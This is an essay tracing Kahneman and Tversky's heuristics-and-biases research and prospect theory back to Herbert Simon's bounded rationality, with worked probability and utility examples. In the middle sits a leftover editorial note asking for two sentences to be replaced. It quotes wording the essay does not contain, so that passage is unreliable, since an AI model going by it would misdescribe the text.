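# Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics-and-biases program and its descent from Herbert Simon's bounded rationality

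## What Herbert Simon meant by bounded rationality

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky were Israeli psychologists who, from about 1970, studied how people judge probabilities and choose between risky options. They found that people's answers depart in predictable directions from probability theory and from the economists' theory of choice. Their research is known as the heuristics-and-biases program. A heuristic is a simple procedure that replaces a harder calculation or search. A bias is a systematic departure from the answer that some accepted theory gives as correct. Kahneman and Tversky inferred which heuristics people use from the biases those heuristics produce.

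Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American a generation older than Kahneman and Tversky, trained in political science and went on to work in economics, psychology, computer science and management. In *What Simon Says*, Heukelom (2006) counted 684 publications by Simon and found one theme running through them, how people make decisions. Simon used the term "bounded rationality" for decision making by agents with limited information and computing power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he introduced the term in a 1957 book, though the idea goes back at least to his *Administrative Behavior* of 1947.

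Kahneman called his work with Tversky a map of Simon's bounded rationality. What did they take from Simon, and what did they change?

### Two standards for judgment and choice

Calling an answer an error requires a normative model, which is a theory of how people ought to judge or choose. Two such models matter here, one for choices and one for beliefs.

Expected utility theory covers choices. Each option leads to possible consequences x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the person attaches to each consequence a number u(x), its utility, for how much she values it. The worth of the option is the sum of p times u(x) over all its consequences:

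V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

A decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected utility, V. If her utility equals the money she wins or loses, a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the gamble is worth nothing. But utility need not equal money, and a person who values each further euro less than the last can reasonably turn down a gamble that makes money on average.

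In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet three conditions chooses as if she were maximizing this sum. She must be able to rank any two options, and her rankings must not be circular. If she ranks one option between a better and a worse, some gamble on the better and the worse must be exactly as good to her as the one in between. And if she prefers P to Q, mixing the same third option into both, in the same proportion, must not change that preference. She need not actually calculate the sum, because the theorem concerns only the pattern of her choices. It leaves open how she makes them, which is what Simon cared about.

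Bayes' rule covers beliefs. It fixes how far new evidence should move an opinion, and it is simplest in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of the hypothesis before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose one person in a hundred has an illness, so the prior odds are 1 to 99, and a test is nine times as likely to come back positive for a sick person as for a healthy one. After a positive result, the odds are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 8 percent. Simon mostly objected to expected utility theory, and Bayes' rule becomes prominent later, in Kahneman and Tversky's work.

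### What the classical model requires

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) returned to a puzzle he had come across in Milwaukee in 1934 and 1935. The school board and the city's public works department ran the public playgrounds together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the recreation program's purpose, and neither seemed to be after the other's territory. Yet they argued continually over how to divide money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. According to Simon's economics books, they should move money from one use to the other until the last dollar spent on each brought the same return.

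The administrators did not do this, and Simon concluded that they could not. Nobody could measure what a dollar of upkeep or a dollar of supervision produced, and the two men's rough ideas of it conflicted. The public works administrator saw a playground as a patch of green in a gray city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children could play together with adult guidance. Each judged the spending by a nearer goal that he could connect with his own actions, a habit that organization theorists call subgoal identification.

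A single example recalled four decades later is weak evidence, but Simon had stronger evidence from 1958, when he and a colleague named Dearborn used data on how businessmen read a case from a business-policy casebook. Sales and accounting executives mostly thought the company had a sales problem, while manufacturing executives thought it had an internal organization problem.

The classical model of rational choice leaves all of this out. As Simon described it, the decision maker must know every alternative open to her and know, or be able to compute, the consequences of each. She must also be certain how she values those consequences now and will value them later, and be able to compare them all, however different, by one consistent measure of utility. Simon had already noted in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that this model leaves no room for unanticipated consequences.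 The common measure troubled him as much as the computation did. Someone weighing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige may have no rate at which to exchange one for another.

Chess shows the size of the computing problem. Sixteen moves in the middle game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. A player who needs only a good move, not the best one, can examine far fewer. Simon tried a selective procedure on two middle-game positions. He looked for a move that leads to a clearly won position, checked the opponent's replies, and dropped the move if one of them spoiled it. This reduced the number of lines to examine to below a hundred in each position.

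Simon acknowledged in 1955 that he had proved little. He wrote that there was no evidence that people perform the classical computations in choices of any complexity, but he could not rule out that they do so unconsciously. His own proposals rested on what he called "casual empiricism". By 1978 he could cite field studies of companies, though he admitted that these were mostly case studies that nobody yet knew how to use as a formal test.

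Economists had a reply that did not depend on what people can compute. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory should be judged by its predictions, so it hardly matters whether people really calculate as long as markets behave as if they did. Simon gave two answers. First, researchers can test the assumptions directly by watching people decide. Second, most of the facts about markets that economists cite in favor of maximizing also fit other rules. Demand curves slope downward, for instance, but Gary Becker, a defender of the classical theory, showed in 1962 that they would do so under many decision rules, including some quite irrational ones, because a price rise reduces what people can afford. The second answer seems as damaging to rival theories, including bounded rationality, as to the classical one, since a fact that fits every rule is not evidence for any of them.

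### Search, aspiration level and satisficing

Simon's replacement for the classical model begins with search. In the classical model, the options are given from the start, but a real decision maker has to find them, usually one at a time, and therefore needs a rule for when to stop.

In the 1955 paper, Simon derives the rule from a drastic simplification of utility. The person sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of grading each one on a fine scale. The line between them is her aspiration level, a term Simon took from the psychology of Kurt Lewin and others. She examines alternatives in the order they turn up and takes the first one that reaches the level. If she has several goals with no common measure, she can set a level for each and accept the first alternative that meets them all, so the job hunter doesn't have to compare climate and prestige on a single scale.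 Simon called this satisficing in a companion paper of 1956.

A searcher may find that no available alternative is satisfactory, or that nearly all are. Simon handled both cases by letting the aspiration level fall when good alternatives are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find. A more persistent searcher might instead keep her level unchanged and search more widely.

Simon illustrated the idea with the sale of a house. Suppose a seller will accept 250,000, and offers of 210,000, 235,000, 255,000 and 290,000 arrive in turn. She has to answer each before she hears the next. She refuses the first two and takes the third, so she never learns that the fourth would have brought her 35,000 more. To decide, she needed only a minimum price and the ability to tell whether an offer met it, not a probability distribution over future offers.

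An optimal stopping rule requires the seller to know and calculate much more. In the appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon worked out that the best acceptance price on each day is the sale price she can expect if she refuses today and acts optimally from tomorrow on. To compute it, she must know how likely each possible offer is on every later day and reason backward from the last day.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the seller gets one offer a day, equally likely to be any of the four amounts above, and must sell by the fourth day. On that day she has to accept whatever is offered, which averages 247,500, so on the third day she should accept anything higher than that. If the house is still unsold when the third day begins, she can therefore expect 260,000 on average, which becomes her minimum on the second day. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 267,500 on the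 first. Given the actual run of offers, she too would take the third. Over many such sales she would average 273,125, while a satisficer who held to 250,000 until the deadline would average 269,375.

The loss from doing without the distribution is small, but it depends on the aspiration level of 250,000. In the same market, a seller who held out for 300,000 would wait until the last day, and one who would settle for 200,000 would take the first offer. Both would average 247,500. The satisficing rule itself does not include a way to set the aspiration level. Simon's answer was again adjustment. The seller starts with a high price and changes it in response to the offers she sees until one meets it. He thought that aspirations which adapt in this way might even match optimal choice in the long run, once search costs are counted, but he offered no proof.

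George Stigler built a theory of search in 1961 on the principle that a sensible person stops when one more look would cost more, in time and money, than it is likely to bring. An economist may therefore see bounded rationality as optimizing under another name. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), in *Bounding rationality to the world*, explain why adding search costs makes the theory less plausible as psychology. To find the best stopping point, the searcher must foresee what further search would turn up, what it would cost, and what she would miss in the meantime, which is a harder problem than the one she could not solve before. Simon had said much the same in 1955, when he wrote that one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence if people knew these costs, but that in general they do not.

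Simon did not reject optimization altogether. In his Nobel lecture he described two ways of coping with a problem too large to solve exactly. One can simplify the world until the optimum is computable, or keep the world fairly realistic and look for a solution that is good enough. Simon had taken the first approach himself, with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth, for factories that face fluctuating orders and can hold stock to keep employment steady. The exact problem required too much computation, so they assumed that all the costs were quadratic. Under that assumption the best decision rule is linear, and planners need only the expected level of future sales, not the rest of the distribution. The rule is optimal in the simplified world but at best satisfactory in a real factory. Simon counted both approaches as satisficing and held that neither is better in general.

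### The two blades

The limits described so far are mostly in the decision maker, but Simon's 1956 paper examined the environment. He argued that the environments to which organisms must adapt have properties that allow simpler ways of choosing, so an organism may get by with far less calculation than economic theory assumes.

In *Invariants of Human Behavior*, Simon (1990) later compared human rational behavior to a pair of scissors, which needs both blades to cut. One blade is the structure of the task environment, and the other is the computing capacity of the actor. If every offer in the house seller's market dropped by 50,000 and she still held out for 250,000, she would refuse everyone until the deadline. Her sound procedure would have become a poor one, though neither her mind nor her rule had changed. Todd and Gigerenzer conclude that no one can call a strategy rational or irrational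 without examining the environment where it is used.

Some researchers with their own program to defend read Simon's texts as more uniform than they are. Petracca (2024), in *A double-edged metaphor*, finds three versions of bounded rationality in Simon's work: the adaptive one he is well known for, one driven by cognition, and one driven by the environment. A later researcher could study only the mind's limits and still quote Simon in support.

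Simon was also loose about the standard by which he judged people. On Heukelom's reading, he thought very little behavior irrational, because he judged it relative to a person's goals, her surroundings and her means of computing. She would be irrational only if she knowingly chose against her own goals, as when someone who cares only about speed, and knows the plane is faster, drives from Los Angeles to New York. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Simon's early writings kept expected utility as the norm for rational choice, and that in 1957 he described people as satisficing because they "have not the wits to maximize", which makes satisficing sound like a shortfall.

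I would not try to reconcile the two.

*Rationality, bounded* (Simon, 2008), a dictionary entry in an edition published after Simon's death, leans toward the milder view. It defines bounded rationality as rational choice that takes the decision maker's cognitive limits into account. Becker used "irrational" for any deviation from utility maximization, and Simon remarked in a footnote to his Nobel lecture that what he called bounded rationality was therefore irrationality in Becker's vocabulary.

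---

Two sentences above need replacing before use:

- In the paragraph on Friedman, the sentence beginning "The second answer seems to me-too theories" is garbled. It should read: "The second answer cuts both ways, since a fact that fits every rule supports none of them, bounded rationality included."
- In the last paragraph, "I would not try to reconcile the two" breaks the third-person rule. It should read: "The two positions do not fit together easily."

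## The 1974 Science paper: three heuristics measured against probability theory

Simon wrote mainly about how people choose, whereas Tversky and Kahneman started with how people estimate probabilities. When they began, many psychologists thought people did this fairly well. Lejarraga and Hertwig recount that in 1967 Peterson and Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments on statistical intuitions and concluded that probability theory and statistics could serve as the basis for a psychology of inference. Tversky and Kahneman rejected that conclusion in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), an eight-page paper in *Science* that did not cite Simon. They proposed that people rely on a few heuristics instead.

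### Inferring a heuristic from its errors

Tversky and Kahneman explained heuristics by analogy with vision. People judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. This works up to a point, because in any one scene, more distant objects look more blurred. But people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on a clear day. An observer could infer from these errors alone that people were relying on clarity.

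The experiments follow the same logic. Tversky and Kahneman took a rule of probability or statistics as the standard, then varied something that changes the correct answer under that rule but makes no difference to a person using the suspected heuristic. If people's answers stayed the same, Tversky and Kahneman inferred that they were using the heuristic.

The method needs problems in which the heuristic and the rule give different answers, so it can reveal a heuristic but not how often that heuristic misleads people in ordinary life. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the heuristics are "highly economical and usually effective", but none of their experiments tested this claim. Testing it would require a survey of the environments in which people use the heuristics. Clarity, for example, is a good guide to distance as long as visibility doesn't change. Simon had argued that rational behavior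 depends on the structure of the environment as well as on the mind's computational limits.

### Representativeness

A person who judges by representativeness estimates the probability that something belongs to a class by how closely it resembles a typical member. But that probability also depends on the size of the class, which has no effect on resemblance. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) tested whether people take class size into account. They told 85 participants that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. One description was of Jack, who took no interest in politics and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

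Suppose Jack's description is four times as likely to fit an engineer as a lawyer. Bayes' rule then gives:

With 70 engineers: 70/30 × 4 = 9.33, a probability of 0.90

With 30 engineers: 30/70 × 4 = 1.71, a probability of 0.63

The likelihood ratio of 4 is only an assumption, but any ratio cancels out when the two groups are compared. The odds with 70 engineers should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44 times the odds with 30.

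The actual estimates averaged 55 percent in the group with 70 engineers and 50 percent in the group with 30, so the odds were only about 1.2 times as high in the first group. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman called the two sets of judgments "essentially the same", but their 1973 paper had more exactly reported a small but statistically significant difference. People gave far too little weight to the base rate, the share of engineers in the group, but they did not ignore it entirely.

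When participants had no description, they used the base rate correctly and answered 70 or 30 percent. They should have done the same for Dick, an able and well-liked man of 30 whose description Kahneman and Tversky wrote to reveal nothing about his job. The median answer for Dick was 50 percent in both groups.

Kahneman and Tversky also measured resemblance directly, which matters because neglect of base rates does not by itself prove that people judge by resemblance. They wrote a sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly and rather unsociable student. One group ranked nine fields of graduate study by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each, and 114 graduate students in psychology ranked the fields by how likely he was to be in them. The two groups' average ranks correlated at 0.97. The likelihood ranks correlated at −0.65 with a third group's estimates of the size of each field. More than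 95 percent of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although the third group estimated humanities and education to be about three times as large. The psychology students also distrusted the sketch, expecting predictions from the kind of personality test behind it to be right only 23 percent of the time.

Resemblance also does not depend on sample size. In a problem from the 1974 article, a town has a large hospital with about 45 births a day and a small one with about 15. Tversky and Kahneman asked 95 undergraduates which hospital recorded more days in a year on which over 60 percent of the babies were boys. Of these, 21 chose the large hospital, 21 chose the small one, and 53 thought the numbers would be about the same. The correct answer is the small hospital, where such a day requires at least 10 boys out of 15. This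 has a probability of about 0.15 and should happen on about 55 days a year. The large hospital needs at least 28 boys out of 45, which has a probability of about 0.07 and should happen on about 25 days. A day with 60 percent boys resembles the general population equally well in either hospital, so a person judging by resemblance has no reason to choose between them.

### Availability

People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman called availability. Participants heard lists of well-known men and women and judged whether each list had more men or more women. They wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. When 195 Canadian undergraduates later judged similar lists, the bias was much weaker, about a seventh of a standard deviation.

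The best-known demonstration is in *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973). They asked 152 participants whether R appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words of three or more letters, and asked the same about K, L, N and V. All five letters are more common in third place, but it is easier to think of words by their first letter. Of the participants, 105 chose first place for most of the five letters.

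The choice of letters may also explain the result. Lola Lopes and Gregg Oden pointed out in 1991 that 12 of the 20 English consonants are more common in first place, so these five are untypical. Someone who knew only the general tendency would choose first place for all five without trying to recall any words.

Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, tested both explanations in German, using vowels as well as consonants and second place instead of third. They first measured availability, which Tversky and Kahneman had not done in the letter study. People found words faster when the letter came first, and usually produced more of them, so availability predicts a general bias toward first place. Other participants' judgments showed no such bias. They mostly followed the true proportions, although people overestimated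 low ones and underestimated high ones. This counts against availability as an explanation of letter judgments, but the study was not a direct replication because it used a different language and different positions.

Others tried to replicate the letter study both before and after this attempt, although Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist and the program's most persistent critic, has called it the first and so far the only one. Sedlmeier and his coauthors cite a one-page replication from 1991, and Ebersole et al. (2016) repeated the study with the original letters and positions as part of Many Labs 3, a replication project spread over many universities. Of 3,088 participants, 1,612 (52 percent) chose first place for most of the letters, compared with 69 percent in 1973, and the effect fell from 0.82 standard deviations to 0.09. For R there was no reliable difference, and for N most people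 correctly chose third place. Yet when participants estimated how often each letter appears in the two positions, they leaned toward first place by half a standard deviation. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the result as a success on the basis of these estimates.

The even split in the choices is still far from correct, because the five letters appear about twice as often in third place as in first. But people who were guessing would also split evenly. The estimates are therefore better evidence for a bias, though they do not show that ease of recall caused it.

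Other studies have tried to separate ease from the number of examples. In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those asked for twelve, the harder task, rated themselves as less assertive. Many similar results followed, but the Replication Index blog post *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reanalyzes a meta-analysis of them and concludes that publication bias alone could account for its 200 significant findings. The only registered replication didn't support the effect either.

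The number of examples people can recall has predicted their judgments better. In *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) asked participants which of two risks kills more people each year and tested how well four possible mechanisms fitted the answers. Recalling cases and a memory for frequencies that blurs the extremes, as in the German letter study, fitted best and did almost equally well.

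### Anchoring

In anchoring, people start from an initial value and adjust it too little. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among participants who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

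A person can also create an anchor by starting a calculation and not finishing it. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The first few steps give a larger number in descending order, and both groups adjusted far too little from their partial results.

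Tversky and Kahneman also used anchoring to explain a result of Maya Bar-Hillel's. Most of her participants would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag with 90 percent red marbles than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. Seven in a row has a probability of 0.9⁷, about 0.48, so they preferred the worse bet. If people start from the 90 percent and adjust too little, they will overestimate the chance that a long series of likely events will all happen. Tversky and Kahneman thought this was why people are too optimistic about plans with many steps.

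Anchoring has replicated well. In the first Many Labs project (2014), Klein and colleagues put four anchoring questions to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found larger effects than the original study had. In one question, people estimated the distance from San Francisco to New York after reading either that it was more than 1,500 miles or that it was less than 6,000. Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, these anchors carry a little information, so the project confirmed that anchors pull estimates toward them but not that a random number is enough to do so.

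### What counts as an error

Decision theorists at the time mostly treated a probability as a person's own degree of belief. Two people could give the same event different probabilities, as long as each person's probabilities were coherent, meaning that they did not contradict one another. Tversky and Kahneman thought this requirement too weak. Someone who commits the gambler's fallacy thinks tails becomes more likely with every additional head. His probabilities for runs of tosses can be coherent and still conflict with his belief that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that a rational person's probabilities must be compatible with the person's "entire web of beliefs", and they admitted that no simple formal procedure can check this.

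In the experiments, Kahneman and Tversky checked answers against a single rule. This is a simpler test than consistency with a person's other beliefs, and the two do not always agree. The psychology students who ranked fields for Tom W. fail both tests, because they relied on a sketch they did not trust. A student who has never grasped that small samples vary more may get the hospital problem wrong without contradicting anything else he believes. He is still wrong about the number of days, which can be shown without a theory of rationality. The engineer–lawyer study is the most open to objection, because Bayes' rule gives the stated answer only if the participant believes that the descriptions were drawn at random.

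Carelessness does not explain the errors. Participants in the engineer–lawyer study neglected prior probabilities even though Kahneman and Tversky had promised them a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's estimates, and several other errors also persisted despite rewards for correct answers. Researchers trained in statistics avoided elementary mistakes such as the gambler's fallacy, but they too neglected prior probabilities when they answered more intricate problems intuitively.

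Experience often fails to correct these errors, and can even reinforce them. Flight instructors told Kahneman and Tversky that trainees usually did worse after praise for a smooth landing and better after harsh criticism for a rough one. The instructors concluded that criticism works and praise does harm. But an exceptionally good or bad landing is partly luck, so the next one will usually be closer to the trainee's average, whatever the instructor says.

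In a 1971 survey, Tversky and Kahneman found that research psychologists made a related mistake about their own work, trusting small samples too much and greatly overestimating how often results from them would replicate. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), forecasters recruited partly through a society for decision research traded on whether 28 classic findings in social psychology and decision making would replicate. Their prices implied that 70 percent would, and 57 percent did. These forecasters were also too optimistic, but the error was modest, and they knew that the new samples would be large.

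### The dispute over norms

Gigerenzer (1991) argued in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* that most of these supposed errors do not violate probability theory. Many statisticians are frequentists, who define probability as the relative frequency of an event in a long series. For a frequentist, the probability that one particular man is an engineer has no meaning, so a participant's estimate of it cannot be wrong.

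Gigerenzer's later memoir of the dispute, *The rationality wars* (2024), sums up the opposing position with the line that people "do not appear to follow the calculus of chance". He cites page 237 of the 1974 article, but that article runs from page 1124 to page 1131, and the line comes from the 1973 paper on prediction. The next sentence in that paper adds that heuristics sometimes yield reasonable judgments, so the claim is less sweeping than his quotation suggests.

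Gigerenzer's best evidence concerns the engineer–lawyer study. Kahneman and Tversky told participants that the descriptions had been drawn at random, but the two had made the descriptions up. A participant who suspected this had little reason to use the base rate and could sensibly answer 50 percent for Dick, whose description gave no clue to his profession. In 1988 Gigerenzer and two colleagues let participants draw the descriptions from a real urn, and base-rate neglect largely disappeared. That result fits the idea that the original participants doubted the random draw. It also fits the "web of beliefs" standard, under which people should use a base rate only if they believe it applies. But drawing from an urn also reminds people of the base rate, so the improvement does not prove that the original participants had reasoned well.

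Much of the later argument was about a problem in Tversky and Kahneman (1983), *Extensional vs. Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman named Linda in a way that suggested a feminist and not a bank teller, then asked whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. In one version, 85 percent of participants chose the second option. That option cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy.

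Gigerenzer objected that "probable" has everyday meanings, such as "plausible", that make the popular answer reasonable. He preferred to ask how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. The fallacy largely disappears when the question is asked this way.

Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996. They defended the use of probabilities for single events, arguing that people can understand them and that they must obey the axioms of probability, and called Gigerenzer's position "normative agnosticism". They also pointed to their own 1983 finding that questions about frequencies reduce conjunction errors. To show that frequencies do not always help, they asked Stanford students about 1,000 women who fit Linda's description. Most students who estimated the numbers of both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers gave at least as many bank tellers.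 But students who estimated only feminist bank tellers gave higher numbers than students who estimated only bank tellers.

In his reply the same year, Gigerenzer denied being agnostic about norms. He argued that a norm has to take account of a problem's content and how people understand it, and he objected that "representativeness" and "availability" were labels too vague to test. The letter studies support his objection to availability, since researchers had to supply their own definition of ease of recall before they could derive a prediction. The objection is less fair to representativeness, which Kahneman and Tversky had measured separately in the Tom W. study. His objection to single-event probabilities does not apply to the hospital or letter problems, because both are already about frequencies.

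In 2001 Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, tried to settle the question about Linda with joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Hertwig thought that frequency questions remove the effect, and that much of what remained came from the word "and". "Bank tellers and active feminists" can mean people who are both, or the two groups combined. The experiments therefore compared "and" with the clearer "and are". Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed about what the results meant.

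Cheng, Fong and colleagues later closely replicated the joint study with 1,032 participants, each of whom saw only one version of the question. Their results for the Linda problem supported Tversky and Kahneman. Together with the Stanford result, this suggests that frequencies help mainly by letting people see that one group contains the other, and that people lose much of the benefit when they cannot compare the two.

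## Prospect theory (1979) and its use in behavioral economics

Kahneman and Tversky also studied choices between gambles, using expected utility theory as the standard, and published the results as *Prospect Theory* (1979) in the economics journal *Econometrica*. "Prospect" is their word for a gamble with stated outcomes and probabilities. Students and university faculty answered the problems for imaginary money. The amounts were large compared with the median Israeli family's net income of about 3,000 Israeli pounds a month.

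### Choices that break expected utility theory

In each of these four problems, 95 people chose between a chance of 4,000 and a better chance of 3,000.

| Problem | Chose the 4,000 option | Chose the 3,000 option |
|---|---|---|
| Win 4,000 with probability 0.80, or 3,000 for sure | 20% | 80% |
| Win 4,000 with probability 0.20, or 3,000 with probability 0.25 | 65% | 35% |
| Lose 4,000 with probability 0.80, or 3,000 for sure | 92% | 8% |
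| Lose 4,000 with probability 0.20, or 3,000 with probability 0.25 | 42% | 58% |

The majority choices for gains contradict each other under expected utility theory. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, they imply:

Sure 3,000 preferred: u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000), so u(3,000)/u(4,000) > 0.80

4,000 at 0.20 preferred: 0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), so u(3,000)/u(4,000) < 0.80

No utility function fits both preferences, however cautious the person is. Each low-probability option is a 25 percent chance of getting the matching high-probability option and a 75 percent chance of getting nothing. Under the third of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, mixing the same thing into both options should not change which one a person prefers. The French economist Maurice Allais had used choices of this kind to attack expected utility theory in 1953, and economists now call the pattern the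 common-ratio effect.

Group percentages do not show how many individuals contradicted themselves. If the same 95 people answered both problems, at least 45 percent must have chosen the majority option in both. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that over half of their respondents violated expected utility theory, but nobody can check this because the raw data are lost.

Preferences reverse when the outcomes are losses, a pattern Kahneman and Tversky called the reflection effect. Most people chose an 80 percent risk of losing 4,000 over a sure loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average. A general dislike of risk might explain why people prefer a sure gain of 3,000, but it predicts that they would also choose the sure loss.

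Another pair of problems showed that people think in gains and losses rather than total wealth. Kahneman and Tversky asked 70 people to imagine receiving 1,000 and then choosing between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more, and 84 percent took the sure 500. Another 68 people imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000, and 69 percent gambled. Counting the initial sum, both groups were choosing between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

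### How prospect theory works

Prospect theory divides a choice into two phases. In the editing phase, the person simplifies the options. She codes outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what she has now. She may also round off awkward numbers, discard an option that is plainly worse than another, or ignore whatever the options have in common.

A two-stage game shows the effect of canceling. The first stage has a 75 percent chance of ending the game with nothing. Before it starts, players must choose what they will get if they reach the second stage: a sure 3,000 or an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Overall, the choice is between a 25 percent chance of 3,000 and a 20 percent chance of 4,000, as in the table. Yet 78 percent of 141 people chose the 3,000, apparently because they ignored the stage that both options shared.

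In the evaluation phase, the person assigns a value to each edited option and picks the highest. For a gamble that yields x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing:

V = π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y)

A slightly different formula applies when a gamble guarantees some minimum gain or loss. The function v gives the value of a gain or loss. It is concave for gains, so each further pound won adds less value than the last, and convex for losses, so each further pound lost hurts less than the last. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property called loss aversion.

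The function π converts probabilities into decision weights, which are larger than small probabilities and smaller than moderate or high ones. Decision weights differ from beliefs, since a person can know that a coin is fair and still give heads a weight below one half. Overweighting small probabilities helps explain why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. In the 1979 study, 72 percent preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of 5,000 to a sure 5, while 83 percent preferred losing 5 for certain to the same small chance of losing 5,000.

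### The cumulative version of 1992

The original formula can rank a worse gamble above a better one when the worse gamble has several unlikely outcomes. If a 5 percent chance gets a weight of 0.13 and a 10 percent chance gets 0.19, then a gamble with a 5 percent chance of 100 and a 5 percent chance of 99 gets a total weight of 0.26. The formula therefore ranks it above a 10 percent chance of 100, even though the 10 percent chance of 100 is plainly better. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky relied on the editing phase to remove such inferior gambles.

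Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, avoided the problem with a method adopted from economists. They ranked the outcomes and applied the weighting function to the probability of doing at least as well as each one. The prize of 100 still gets 0.13, but the prize of 99 gets only the difference between 0.19 and 0.13. The new version of the theory also covers gambles with any number of outcomes, allows different weights for gains and losses, and applies to events without stated probabilities, such as football results.

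To estimate the functions, they had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts. The median results were:

Value of a gain: v(x) = x^0.88

Value of a loss: v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88

Weight for gains: w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61

For losses the exponent in the weighting formula was 0.69. With the values for gains, probabilities of 0.80, 0.20 and 0.25 get weights of about 0.61, 0.26 and 0.29. Setting the value of 4,000 at 1 makes 3,000 worth 0.75^0.88, or 0.78. The 1979 choices then come out as follows:

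Sure 3,000: 0.78, against 4,000 at 0.80: 0.61

3,000 at 0.25: 0.29 × 0.78 = 0.23, against 4,000 at 0.20: 0.26

The estimates for gains reproduce both majority choices between gains, and the estimates for losses reproduce both majority choices between losses. Without the probability weights, a person with this value function would take the 4,000 option in both problems involving gains, because 3,000 has 0.78 times the value of 4,000, while the chance of winning 4,000 is 0.80 times the chance of winning 3,000. The estimates came from different people choosing among much smaller sums, though Tversky and Kahneman knew about the 1979 choices when they selected the formulas.

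### How much of this is Simon's?

The editing phase is close to Simon's bounded rationality. A person who cancels a stage shared by the options or rounds a probability simplifies the problem but risks a worse decision. Kahneman and Tversky also allowed the reference point to be an aspiration level instead of current wealth. For Simon, a search ends when an option meets this level, but in prospect theory the level only marks the zero point on a scale. The person still evaluates every option and chooses the one with the highest weighted sum.

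In 2010, Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that prospect theory repairs expected utility theory by adding parameters where it fails to fit, without describing how anyone decides. In the title of their paper, they asked whether behavioral economics was neoclassical economics in disguise. Taken literally, the 1992 formula requires more calculation than expected utility theory. A person has to rank the outcomes, add up and transform probabilities, and subtract one result from the next before multiplying and summing.

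Tversky and Kahneman offered prospect theory as "a descriptive, not a normative, theory", and a formula can describe people's choices without describing the thinking behind them. They acknowledged that people use many shortcuts on complex problems, but thought these were hard to formalize because they vary with a problem's wording and context. It is reasonable to defend the theory as a description of choices alone, but this defense resembles Milton Friedman's "as if" argument, which Simon had rejected.

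In 2006, Gigerenzer and two colleagues proposed an alternative, the priority heuristic, which specifies the steps a person follows in choosing. For gains, she first compares the worst outcomes and takes the option with the better one if they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize. Otherwise she compares the probabilities of the worst outcomes and, if they differ by at least 0.10, takes the option whose worst outcome is less likely. If they do not, she takes the option with the larger top prize. In the first problem in the table, the worst outcomes are 3,000 and nothing, so she takes the sure 3,000. In the second, both worst outcomes are nothing and their probabilities, 0.75 and 0.80, differ by only 0.05, so she takes the chance of 4,000. A parallel rule for losses gives the other two majority choices.

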